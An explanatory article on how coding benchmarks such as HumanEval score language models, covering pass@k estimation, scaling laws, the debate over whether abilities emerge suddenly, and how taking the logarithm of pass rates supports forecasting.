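# Log pass rates and other smooth metrics for coding benchmarks

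## How coding benchmarks score a model

A coding benchmark is a set of programming problems for measuring how well a language model writes software. A language model is an AI model that produces text or code one short fragment (a "token") at a time. On most coding benchmarks, a computer runs the model's program for each problem against tests and records a pass or a fail. The model's score is the percentage of problems it passed.

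Such a score is easy to interpret but coarse at the low end. Suppose a model's chance of solving a typical problem rises a hundredfold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. On a benchmark of 164 problems, with one attempt at each, the expected number of passes rises only from about 0.02 to 1.6. Smooth metrics are measures that register such changes. The main one is the logarithm of the pass rate, which OpenAI used to predict part of GPT-4's performance from much smaller models. Others measure how likely a model is to produce a known correct program, or give partial credit to programs that nearly work. Researchers use smooth metrics mainly for forecasting. If a quantity changes steadily from small models to large ones, they can try extending the curve to models that nobody has trained yet.

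### From prompt to verdict

Much of the work on smooth metrics for code uses one benchmark, HumanEval. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) released it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, together with Codex, a family of OpenAI models trained on Python code from GitHub. HumanEval has 164 problems, with an average of 7.7 tests each, and they are roughly as difficult as easy job-interview questions. The team wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large fraction of GitHub, which contains many solutions to existing puzzles. For example, more than ten public repositories held solutions to problems from the contest site Codeforces.

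In one of the 164 problems, the model has to write a Python function that adds up the odd numbers in even positions of a list. It receives the function's first line, or signature, `def solution(lst):`, which fixes the function's name and its one input. Below that is a docstring, which describes the task in ordinary English and gives three examples. For the list [5, 8, 7, 1], the answer is 12. Python counts positions from zero, so 5 and 7 are in positions 0 and 2, while the 1 is in position 3 and doesn't count.

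The model continues from there, writing the body of the function token by token. The evaluation software stops it when it begins something new, such as a second function, because otherwise it would keep going. The software then runs the function on the problem's tests, which were not in the prompt. It does this in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, because unreviewed code could damage the machine.

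One correct Codex program used a single line to sum every element whose position is even and whose value is odd. A program that ignored positions and summed all the odd numbers would return 13 for the list above. The software records a 1 if every test passes and a 0 if any test fails, so a program with one small mistake gets the same score as a program that crashes immediately.

### Tests instead of text comparison

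In 2021 the more common method was to compare the model's program with a reference solution, a known correct program that comes with the problem. The comparison could require an exact match or use a similarity score such as BLEU, which comes from machine translation and counts shared sequences of words. Chen and colleagues objected that a great many programs can do the same thing, and a text comparison rewards only those that resemble the reference. To check this, they computed BLEU scores for programs from the largest Codex model and plotted correct and incorrect programs separately for four random problems. The two groups overlapped heavily, and incorrect programs often had the higher score.

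"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code", which introduced HumanEval, also notes that human programmers judge code by running tests. But a small set of tests can let wrong programs pass, so other researchers later built HumanEval+, a version of the benchmark with far more tests.

### Pass rate and pass@k

A language model usually gives different answers when asked the same question again, because at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. So for each problem a model has a pass rate, p, which is the probability that one sampled program passes all the tests. The largest Codex model, which has 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), had a pass rate of 0.17 on the list-summing problem. Its pass rate was 0.9 on an easier problem, adding 1 to every number in a list, and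 0.005 on a harder one, unscrambling a string after another function has rotated its letters in groups of three.

The benchmark pass rate, Q, is the average of p over all the problems. If those three problems were the whole benchmark, Q would be (0.9 + 0.17 + 0.005)/3, or about 0.36.

Researchers also report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes, averaged over problems. On a single problem, k independent samples all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With k = 1 this is p, so pass@1 estimates Q.

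Pass@k has to be calculated for each problem before averaging. With 100 attempts, success is practically certain on the first two of the three problems and has a probability of 1 − 0.995^100, about 0.39, on the hard one. The average of these, pass@100, is about 0.80. Putting the average single-attempt success rate, 0.36, into the formula instead would give a figure indistinguishable from 1.

Pass@k credits a model with the best of its k programs, as if someone had used the tests to choose it. Chen and colleagues sampled 100 programs per problem from a version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions, and at least one was correct on 77.5% of problems. When they instead chose the sample with the highest average token probability, it was correct on 44.5%.

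Nobody knows p exactly, so pass@k needs an estimate. The obvious procedure is to generate k programs per problem and see whether any of them passes, but the result varies a lot from run to run. Chen and colleagues generated a larger number of programs, n = 200 per problem, counted the number c that passed, and used

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over problems, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n.

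There are C(n, k) ways to pick k of the n programs, and C(n − c, k) of those picks contain only failures, so the fraction is the share of picks in which nothing passes. Each pick is a set of k independent samples from the model, so the probability that all of them fail is (1 − p)^k. Averaging over all the picks doesn't change this expected value, so the estimator is unbiased for any n of at least k, meaning that it may be too high or too low on a given run but is right on average. The paper proves this algebraically, using the fact that c follows a binomial distribution and the identity C(n − i, k) · C(n, i) / C(n, k) = C(n − k, i) to reduce the sum to (1 − p)^k. If there are fewer than k failures, every pick contains a success and the estimate is 1.

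Take a problem on which 15 of 200 programs pass. For k = 1 the formula gives 1 − 185/200 = 0.075, the plain share of successes. For k = 10 the fraction is

C(185, 10) / C(200, 10) = (185/200) · (184/199) · … · (176/191) ≈ 0.450,

so the estimate is 0.550. A model that fails on this problem more than nine times in ten has a better than even chance of solving it in ten tries. For k = 100 the estimate is 0.99998. Multiplying the fractions one at a time also keeps the computer away from numbers like C(200, 100), which has 59 digits.

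Putting the observed 0.075 straight into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a slightly lower score, 0.541 for k = 10. This method gives scores that are too low on average because (1 − p)^k is convex, so random errors in the estimate of p raise the apparent chance that all k samples fail. The gap shrinks as the number of samples n grows, so a model could look better merely because someone drew more samples from it. Chen and colleagues found that the gap does not fully close even when n is more than five times k.

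### Repeated sampling and single answers

A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. At a higher temperature, the model picks less probable tokens more often. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Varied attempts help when only one in a hundred has to succeed, but a single attempt does better when it stays close to the model's most probable answer. The value of p therefore depends on the temperature as well as the model, and two published pass rates may not be comparable if the settings differ.

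At temperature 0, the software uses greedy decoding: it always takes the most probable token, so in principle the model gives the same program every time. Generating only one program per problem saves compute, which matters in large experiments. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, tested five OpenAI models on HumanEval+ under 27 different wordings of the prompt. Even with one answer per problem, this came to 22,140 programs. Four of the models used greedy decoding. The fifth, o3-mini, accepts only temperature 1, so its single answers were random draws.

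A single greedy answer gives very little information about p. A problem the model would solve in 40% of samples and one it would never solve can both score 0. The total score can only change in steps of one problem, or about 0.6 percentage points on HumanEval.

### Predicting large models from small ones

Training a large model is expensive, so developers want to know beforehand how well it will perform. The standard measure of the expense is training compute, C (unrelated to C(n, k) above), which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. It grows with the number of parameters and the amount of training text.

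The first metric developers learned to predict was log-perplexity, also known as cross-entropy loss. To compute it, they run the model on text or code it has not trained on, take the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next, and average the results. Lower scores are better, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score ln 2, about 0.69.

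Log-perplexity tends to follow a power law, A·C^(−b), where C is training compute. Taking logarithms gives log A − b·log C, so the points form a straight line on a log-log plot. A developer can train several small models, fit A and b, and extend the line to a model with hundreds of times the compute. This fitted relation is called a scaling law.

Chen and colleagues found a power law for Codex that uses model size in place of compute. Log-perplexity on unseen Python code was close to (N / 59.2 million)^(−0.13), where N is the number of parameters apart from those that represent the vocabulary. Written as A × N^(−b), this has b = 0.13 and A about 10.2. Each tenfold increase in size lowers log-perplexity by about 26%. The formula gives 0.81 for N = 300 million and 0.50 for N = 12 billion, so the typical probability for the correct next token is about 44% at the smaller size and 61% at the larger.

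HumanEval scores for the same family also rose steadily:

| Codex model (parameters) | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 2.0% | 3.6% | 8.6% |
| 85 million | 8.2% | 12.8% | 22.4% |
| 300 million | 13.2% | 20.4% | 36.3% |
| 2.5 billion | 21.4% | 35.4% | 59.5% |
| 12 billion | 28.8% | 46.8% | 72.3% |

These percentages are harder to extrapolate than log-perplexity because they cannot exceed 100, so the curve has to bend somewhere. Chen and colleagues describe its shape as an S-curve in the logarithm of model size. Scores for OpenAI's general-purpose GPT models, which lacked the extra training on code, were even harder to extrapolate because they were near 0% on HumanEval at every model size.

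### HumanEval in 2026 and its successors

The strongest models now solve nearly all of HumanEval. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes how benchmark scores usually start near the minimum, climb, and then saturate, meaning they bunch together near the maximum, where the differences between models may be noise. Lee's example is MMLU, a general knowledge test on which leading models have been stuck between 88% and 93% since 2024, partly because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

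*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva et al., 2026) says that benchmarks for agents are replacing HumanEval. An agent is a model with tools that let it read files, run commands and try again. The best known of these benchmarks is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and requests from Python projects on GitHub. The model has to change the project's code so that tests for the fix pass and the older tests still pass.

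SWE-bench Verified is no longer a useful measure of frontier models. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* in February 2026. OpenAI had examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve reliably in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, such as tests that required a function name that was not in the problem description. It also got models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to reproduce details of the official fixes from memory, and it stopped reporting the score.

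Then in June Anthropic reported 95.0% for Claude Fable 5, according to DataNorth's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A score of 95.0% on 500 problems leaves only 25 failures. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, so the model must have passed at least 57 that OpenAI's reviewers thought extremely difficult or impossible to pass fairly. The score alone doesn't show whether the model saw the answers in training or is very good at guessing what the tests require.

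OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a substitute. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes a similar format with more varied projects, some of them private to make memorisation less likely. The top result on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

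Leading models still score well below 100% on newer benchmarks. On FrontierCode 2.0, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, according to Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched*. On FrontierSWE v2, Fable 5.2 scored 69.9%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 65.5% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 61.2%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026) presents a benchmark of longer projects from the research group Epoch AI, in which a model has to rebuild an entire program without seeing the original source code.

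HumanEval is still used for scaling studies and for smaller models, which fail often enough for the score to be informative. Cost is a major reason. Ge and colleagues put an average run of one agent on SWE-bench Verified at $350 to $500, so 200 samples per problem, the number used for Codex, would cost $70,000 to $100,000 for a single model. HumanEval samples cost much less because an answer is usually a few lines long.

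Benchmarks with harder tasks still use the same basic scoring. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro both reduce an attempt, which may involve hours of work, to a pass or a fail. GSO, another benchmark that Ge and colleagues studied, does the same, even though its task is to make a program run faster and speed is continuous. An attempt passes only if the program still works correctly and reaches at least 95% of the speed of an expert's version.

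## Why pass/fail scores hide progress

OpenAI's general-purpose GPT models scored near zero on HumanEval. The larger models may have been no better at programming than the smaller ones, or they may have been better and the score was too coarse to show it. A pass/fail score can hide improvement in four ways, each with its own remedy.

### Too few attempts

Suppose a model has the same pass rate on all 164 problems and makes one attempt at each.

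| True pass rate | Expected passes out of 164 | Chance of scoring exactly 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.016 | 98% |
| 0.001 | 0.16 | 85% |
| 0.01 | 1.6 | 19% |

The score is likely to stay at zero through most of this hundredfold improvement. Even the best of the three models has about a one in five chance of solving nothing. If it does solve one or two problems, its true pass rate could easily be 0.5% or 2%.

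The resolution of an evaluation is the smallest difference in pass rate that it can detect. HumanEval has 164 problems, so with one attempt per problem its resolution is 1/164. With 200 attempts per problem there are 32,800 programs, and the expected numbers of passes at pass rates of 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% are about 3, 33 and 328, which are easy to tell apart. More sampling therefore fixes the coarse resolution, if enough compute is available.

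Chen and colleagues report that the GPT models' pass@100 was also near 0%, so measuring their pass rates would have required many more samples. A model with a pass rate of 1 in 1,000 on every problem would have had a pass@100 of about 10%, and one with a pass rate of 1 in 10,000 about 1%, so the typical GPT pass rate was probably around 1 in 10,000 or lower. Pass rates that low can still be rising. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured steady improvement in small models whose pass rates began at around 1 in 100,000.

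### Every part has to be right

A program usually fails if any part of it is wrong. If every token in a 100-token program has to be right, and the model gets each one right independently and with the same probability, the pass rate is the per-token accuracy raised to the power of 100.

| Per-token accuracy | 10-token answer | 100-token program |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.97 | 74% | 5% |
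| 0.99 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.995 | 95% | 61% |

From the top row to the bottom row, the model's mistakes become ten times rarer. The pass rate rises a hundredfold on the long program but by little more than half on the short answer. These are the true pass rates, so the curve would be just as steep with unlimited sampling.

The independence assumption is wrong in practice. Mistakes tend to cluster, because one misreading of the task will produce many wrong tokens in a row. If a model averages one mistake per 100 tokens but the mistakes come in bunches of five, about 82% of its 100-token programs will have no mistakes, compared with 37% if mistakes were independent.

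The calculation also wrongly assumes that only one token is correct at each position. The largest Codex model gave the correct next token of unseen code a typical probability of about 61%. If a HumanEval answer needed 30 particular tokens, that would imply a pass rate below one in a million, yet the model solved 28.8% of the problems. Some of the gap may be because HumanEval is easier than ordinary code, but many choices in a program, such as variable names, can also vary without making it wrong. It makes more sense to apply the calculation only to the few decisions that determine whether the program works.

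Chen and colleagues wrote 13 simple text operations, such as converting a string to lowercase or removing every third character, and asked Codex for functions that performed several in sequence. Each extra operation cut the pass rate by a factor of two to three. If a model gets each operation right 40% of the time, it completes a chain of five about 1% of the time. At 80% per operation, it completes about 33% of such chains, so doubling its reliability on each step raises its pass rate on the whole task 32-fold.

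### One answer instead of many

Under greedy decoding, the score for a problem depends only on which token is most probable at each step. For example, a program might be certain to be correct except for one comparison, where the model must write `<=` but might write `<`. If four models of increasing size give `<=` probabilities of 0.10, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.90, those are also their pass rates under sampling, but their greedy scores are 0, 0, 1 and 1. The greedy score changes only between the second and third models and doesn't reflect the much larger improvements before and after.

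With more than two options, the greedy answer can be wrong even when correct programs are likely as a group. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes how this can happen when a model spreads a large share of its probability over many different successful answers, none of which is its greedy answer. An evaluator who only looks at the greedy answer will conclude that the model lacks the ability.

Greedy decoding can raise scores as well as lower them. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (2024) found that greedy decoding did better than the average of several samples on most benchmarks. Code generation and mathematical reasoning were among the tasks where sampling made the most difference. In the example above, greedy decoding rounds 0.55 up to 1 and 0.45 down to 0. This tends to help strong models and hurt weak ones, which makes the curve between them steeper.

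This matters for trends because greedy decoding can track them with little compute. *PanGu-Coder* (2022), which introduces a code model, drew 50 samples per HumanEval problem and found that the best settings for pass@1 were practically equivalent to greedy decoding. It then used greedy decoding to compare checkpoints from different points in training. Over a whole benchmark, the flips partly even out because, as models grow, they cross the threshold on some problems sooner than on others. The total rises suddenly only if many problems flip at about the same point.

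### Easy and hard problems in one average

The benchmark pass rate, Q, can hide large changes even when each problem's pass rate is known exactly. Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard. A better model raises the pass rate on the easy half from 0.90 to 0.99, so it fails a tenth as often, and on the hard half from 0.0001 to 0.01, a hundredfold gain. Q goes from 45% to 50%. The easy problems contribute 4.5 of those five points and the hard ones only 0.5, even though the gain on the hard half matters to anyone who wants to predict what the next model will be able to do for the first time.

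Gains on some questions can also cancel out losses on others. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, divided the 14,042 multiple-choice questions of MMLU into ten groups by difficulty and examined the results of 56 models. As training compute increased, performance on the hard questions got worse before it got better. Performance on the easy questions improved, dipped, then improved again. The two trends roughly offset each other at first, so the overall score stayed flat until both were rising.

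One of the hard questions is where heat "doesn't flow from". On average, the smaller models gave 29% probability to the option that would be right without the "doesn't", and only 18% to the correct one. A slightly better model can do worse on such a question because it has learned more physics but still fails to account for the negation.

Some of the pattern may come from how Wu and Lo sorted the questions. They ranked them by the smaller models' scores, so the hardest group collects the questions on which those models had become confidently wrong. Cancellation should also matter less for code, because the pass rate on a hard programming problem starts near zero and can't fall much further, whereas guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right.

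### The claim that abilities emerge suddenly

Researchers began to dispute publicly how much these effects explain after *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases where performance stayed near the level of guessing and then rose sharply. The paper called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. This worried people in AI safety, because a dangerous ability might appear without any sign of it in earlier models.

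Arithmetic was one of the clearest examples. On a set of problems that included three-digit addition, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10^22 training operations. Scores for Google's LaMDA models rose sharply at 68 billion parameters and about 10^23 operations.

Another example is Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters and about eight times as much training compute, but no major change of design. GPT-3's flat results were therefore a poor guide to the effect of more compute.

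Wei and colleagues knew that the scoring might be responsible for the jumps. They measured the log-perplexity of the correct answers on six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models. The log-perplexity improved with size even among the smaller LaMDA models, whose scores were no better than chance. But this didn't help them predict the model size at which the scores would jump. They also rescored three tasks with measures that give credit for partly correct text, including BLEU, and the jumps remained. They concluded that strict scoring was at best an incomplete explanation.

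### Three tests of the scoring explanation

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that scoring explains much of the sudden improvement reported as language models grow. Their mathematical model assumes that the log-perplexity of each token follows a power law, A·N^(−b), where N is the number of parameters. The probability of getting a token right is then exp(−A·N^(−b)), and the probability of getting all L tokens of an answer right is exp(−L·A·N^(−b)). The second formula treats the tokens as independent. They acknowledge that this assumption is false, but defend it because the resulting curves look like the published ones.

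If an answer is five tokens long, raising per-token accuracy from 50% to 80% to 95% raises the chance of a perfect answer from 3% to 33% to 77%. The expected number of wrong tokens falls from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25, in direct proportion to the error rate. Researchers who count wrong tokens will therefore see early progress that is almost invisible in the number of perfect answers.

They tested this first on arithmetic, using the four GPT-3 models then publicly available, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in the prompt. When they counted only exact answers, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped as model size increased. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to get the right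 answer, performance improved gradually.

Edit distance is a strange measure of skill at addition. If each digit is a token and the right answer is 378, then 978 and 376 get the same score. The other half of the experiment avoids this problem by keeping the strict score. Schaeffer and colleagues generated more test problems to measure accuracy more finely, and found that even the smallest model was above chance and that accuracy rose smoothly with size. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as their mathematical model predicts. This is better evidence for programming, where a researcher can also take more samples without changing what counts as correct. But it comes from four models, with a 26-fold gap in size between the largest two, so it can't rule out a jump in between.

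For the second test, the researchers surveyed published BIG-Bench results and calculated an emergence score, which divides the total change in performance by the typical change between neighbouring model sizes. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. In a list that Jason Wei had compiled by hand, more than 92% of the emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade awards a point if the correct option has the highest probability, so it flips in the same way as a greedy answer.

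The 92% is less striking if those two metrics are also the most common ones, since metrics that score most of the tasks will account for most of the jumps. A direct comparison is more convincing. The researchers used LaMDA, whose outputs were public, and rescored tasks whose scores had jumped under multiple-choice grade. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which uses the squared errors of the model's probabilities.

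In their third test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct images, on photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. They got the same effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only if a network classified every image in a sequence correctly. The scoring method alone can therefore produce a sudden jump. That doesn't prove it produced the ones in language models, and Schaeffer and colleagues say they are not claiming that emergent abilities are impossible.

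They also answer Wei and colleagues' partial-credit results by pointing out that BLEU is not really smooth, because it multiplies the scores for matching sequences of one, two, three and four words. A three-word answer identical to its reference can get a BLEU score of 0 because it contains no four-word sequence. In simulations, a slight rise in the error rate per token made BLEU fall sharply.

### A smooth cause can have a sudden effect

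The main objection to the mirage argument is that people often care about the strict score. Jason Wei raised this objection in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and knowing that 37 is closer than −2.591 doesn't help them much. Wei agreed that a smooth measure would be very valuable if it let researchers predict the strict score, but he had seen no substantial evidence that any smooth measure did.

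In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares a language model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jumps get higher gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises steeply. Suppose the height of the jumps has a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. An athlete who averages 90 centimetres clears the hurdle about 2% of the time, one who averages 95 clears it 16% of the time, and one who averages 105 clears it 84% of the time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, writes the general case as P(Z > τ), the probability that an underlying score Z exceeds a threshold τ.

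A coding model can improve smoothly, but the change from failing to passing is still real. If one line of a 100-line payment system fails, the customer gets no benefit from the other 99. A model that goes from writing 0.6% of such programs correctly to 61% has become useful in a way it was not before.

Barak also argues that many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, require success at a series of steps, and one error can ruin everything after it. Often nobody can say what the steps are until somebody has solved the task. So a developer might forecast a model's log-perplexity precisely and still not know which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the compute could not.

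The 100-token example shows how uncertain a pass-rate forecast can be. Suppose a developer forecasts a per-token accuracy of 0.99, give or take half a percentage point. The pass rate is 22% at 0.985 and 61% at 0.995. If the accuracy is exactly 0.99 but the developer doesn't know how many tokens matter, the range is even wider, from 61% for 50 tokens to 5% for 300. A developer can narrow the range by fitting the relationship to results from smaller models, but only if those models succeed often enough to give a measurable pass rate.

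There is also evidence that some jumps don't depend on strict scoring. Wu and Lo used a version of the Brier score based only on the probability of the correct option relative to the others, and performance on MMLU and arithmetic still rose sharply past a certain amount of compute. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) likewise found a tipping point on MMLU under continuous measures.

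*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) tested small models that had learned addition from different random starting points on numbers of a length they hadn't seen in training. The results fell into two clusters, even when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the model's worst loss on any token of the answer. If this also happens in larger models, a developer who trains only one model of each size may see a jump, and the model size at which it appears will depend partly on luck.

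*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps but not all. It leaves open which of the others reflect real changes in how a model works internally.

Researchers can meet Wei's objection on coding benchmarks by keeping the tests unchanged and measuring the pass rate much more finely. Hu and colleagues chose this approach because they thought other smooth measures revealed too little about the score people want to predict. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has passed the same tests as one that solves it every time, so its pass rate doesn't have to be converted into a different measure of success.

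## What taking the logarithm of the pass rate does

Even a precisely measured pass rate can be hard to read on a linear scale. A rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 is almost invisible on a chart that runs from 0 to 1, but on a logarithmic scale it takes up as much room as a rise from 1 in 100 to a perfect pass rate.

### Ratios become distances

The natural logarithm of the pass rate p, written ln p, is the exponent to which e (about 2.718) must be raised to give p. It is negative when p is below 1, so researchers usually work with −ln p. This is 0 for a problem the model always solves and grows as success becomes rarer: 2.30 at 1 in 10, 4.61 at 1 in 100, 6.91 at 1 in 1,000 and 9.21 at 1 in 10,000.

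Consecutive numbers in that list differ by 2.30, which is ln 10. In general, ln p₂ − ln p₁ = ln(p₂/p₁), so equal ratios between pass rates become equal differences between their logarithms. Doubling the pass rate lowers −ln p by 0.69, whether p goes from 0.0001 to 0.0002 or from 0.4 to 0.8. Using base-10 logarithms would divide all these numbers by 2.30 without changing how they compare.

### Products become sums

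Suppose a program works only if the model gets n steps right. Let s₁ be the probability of getting the first step right, s₂ the probability of getting the next one right if the first was right, and so on. Then

p = s₁ · s₂ · … · sₙ, and so −ln p = (−ln s₁) + (−ln s₂) + … + (−ln sₙ).

The steps don't have to be independent, because each probability already takes account of the steps before it.

For the chain of five text operations, doubling the model's reliability on each one from 40% to 80% raises the pass rate 32-fold. But −ln p falls only by a factor of about four, from 5 × 0.916 = 4.58 to 5 × 0.223 = 1.12, the same factor as for a single operation. With ten operations, −ln p would start twice as high and fall by the same factor. A longer task therefore has a larger −ln p, but the shape of the trend is the same.

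If only one program is correct and the model samples at temperature 1, then −ln p, where p is the pass rate, is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of that program's tokens. Log-perplexity is the average of those values, so −ln p is the program's log-perplexity multiplied by its length in tokens. For example, a 50-token program with a log-perplexity of 0.1 has −ln p = 5, which is a pass rate of about 0.7%.

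Since log-perplexity tends to follow a power law, −ln p might follow one too. Schaeffer and colleagues relied on this in their mathematical model of emergence, and Hu and colleagues derived it token by token. They start from a scaling law for each token of the answer, in which the negative log-probability falls towards a floor as the model grows. They set the floor to zero, on the grounds that a strong enough model would be sure of the answer, and they assume that every token improves at the same rate. The sum is then a single power law. With training compute in place of model size, it is

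−ln p = A·C^(−b).

This derivation also assumes that one correct program is far more probable than all the others, which is doubtful for code. If a program has 1,000 correct variants with different variable names, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000, the pass rate is 1%. Then −ln p is 4.6 for the pass rate but 11.5 for any single variant. The derivation makes a power law plausible, but testing whether it holds requires measured pass rates.

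### The mean of the logs and the log of the mean

Researchers have to average over a benchmark's many problems, and the result depends on whether they average before or after taking logarithms. For example, a benchmark might have two problems, and a better model might improve only on the hard one.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rates | 0.9 and 0.001 | 0.9 and 0.01 |
| Benchmark pass rate, Q | 0.4505 | 0.455 |
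| −ln Q | 0.797 | 0.787 |
| Average of −ln p | 3.51 | 2.36 |
| Geometric mean of p | 3.0% | 9.5% |

The mean log pass rate is the average of ln p over the problems, so its negative is the fourth row of the table. Exponentiating it gives the geometric mean of the pass rates, which for two problems is the square root of their product. The tenfold gain on the hard problem roughly triples the geometric mean but adds less than half a percentage point to Q.

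The geometric mean is lower than the ordinary mean unless every problem has the same pass rate, in which case the two are equal. They can also move in opposite directions. If the stronger model's pass rates were 0.6 and 0.01, Q would fall from 45% to about 31% while the geometric mean rose from 3.0% to 7.7%. Converting a forecast of the mean log pass rate into a forecast of the benchmark score therefore requires knowing how the pass rates are spread across problems.

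Published scaling laws use both quantities. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) fits a power law to the mean log pass rate. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) cites that report as its motivation but fits the negative logarithm of the benchmark average. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) also uses this negative logarithm, written −ln Q.

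Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, average the negative logarithm of each problem's pass@k. They note that this average can never be lower than the negative logarithm of the mean pass@k, and argue that minimising the first therefore minimises the second. That doesn't follow, because an upper bound can fall a long way without any change in the quantity it bounds. In the table, the average of −ln p falls by a third, while −ln Q falls by about 1%.

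The average of −ln p and −ln Q, where Q is the average pass rate, generally can't both follow a power law. For example, if −ln p follows a power law with the same exponent b on each of two problems, the pass rates might start at about 90% and 0.1%. Each time compute increases enough to halve −ln p on both problems, its average also halves, but −ln Q falls by only about 10%, then 22%, then 36%. On a log-log plot, −ln Q starts almost flat and gets steeper, so a line fitted to small models would predict too low a score for large ones.

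### The S-shaped curve

To get from the power law to a pass rate, reverse the logarithm:

p = exp(−A·C^(−b)).

When compute C is small, A·C^(−b) is large and the pass rate p is close to 0. As C grows, A·C^(−b) shrinks towards 0 and p approaches 1. The graph of p against the logarithm of compute is an S-shaped curve called a Gompertz curve. It is steepest where −ln p = 1, at a pass rate of 1/e, or about 37%. Around that point, each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly 0.85·b to the pass rate, or about 13 percentage points if b is 0.15. The curve levels off near 1 more slowly than it rises from 0.

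Taking logarithms a second time gives

ln(−ln p) = ln A − b·ln C,

which is a straight line with slope −b. A developer can extend it in the same way as a scaling law for log-perplexity, then convert the result back into a pass rate.

Krajewski and colleagues chose the formula because of this shape. On some of their benchmarks, including the science test ARC-Easy, accuracy rose faster and faster as compute grew, then levelled off. An ordinary power law for the score itself can't fit this pattern because it can only flatten out.

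The same formula also appears with the number of attempts, k, in place of compute. In *DecompRL*, Decugis, Gloeckle and colleagues (2026) show that if pass@k equals exp(−A·k^(−b)), then problem difficulty, measured as the logarithm of the number of attempts a problem typically needs, follows a Gumbel distribution. This distribution often describes the largest of many random quantities, so they suggest that a problem may be hard in several hidden ways, with the worst of them setting its overall difficulty. This interpretation applies to repeated attempts and doesn't explain why more training compute should have the same effect.

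### A worked extrapolation

Suppose a developer wants to predict a planned model's pass rate on one problem. The developer measures compute, C, as a fraction of the planned model's compute budget, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, so the planned model is at C = 1. In this invented example, two small models have pass rates of 0.25% at C = 10^(−5) and 5% at C = 10^(−3).

The negative logs are 5.99 and 2.996. A hundredfold increase in compute has halved −ln p, so 100^(−b) = 1/2, and

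b = ln 2 / ln 100 ≈ 0.15.

At C = 1 the factor C^(−b) is also 1, so A is simply the planned model's −ln p. From C = 10^(−3) to C = 1 is one and a half hundredfold steps, so

A = 2.996 / 2^1.5 ≈ 1.06, and p = exp(−1.06) ≈ 35%.

| Compute | −ln p | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10^(−5) (measured) | 5.99 | 0.25% |
| 10^(−4) | 4.24 | 1.4% |
| 10^(−3) (measured) | 3.00 | 5% |
| 10^(−2) | 2.12 | 12% |
| 10^(−1) | 1.50 | 22% |
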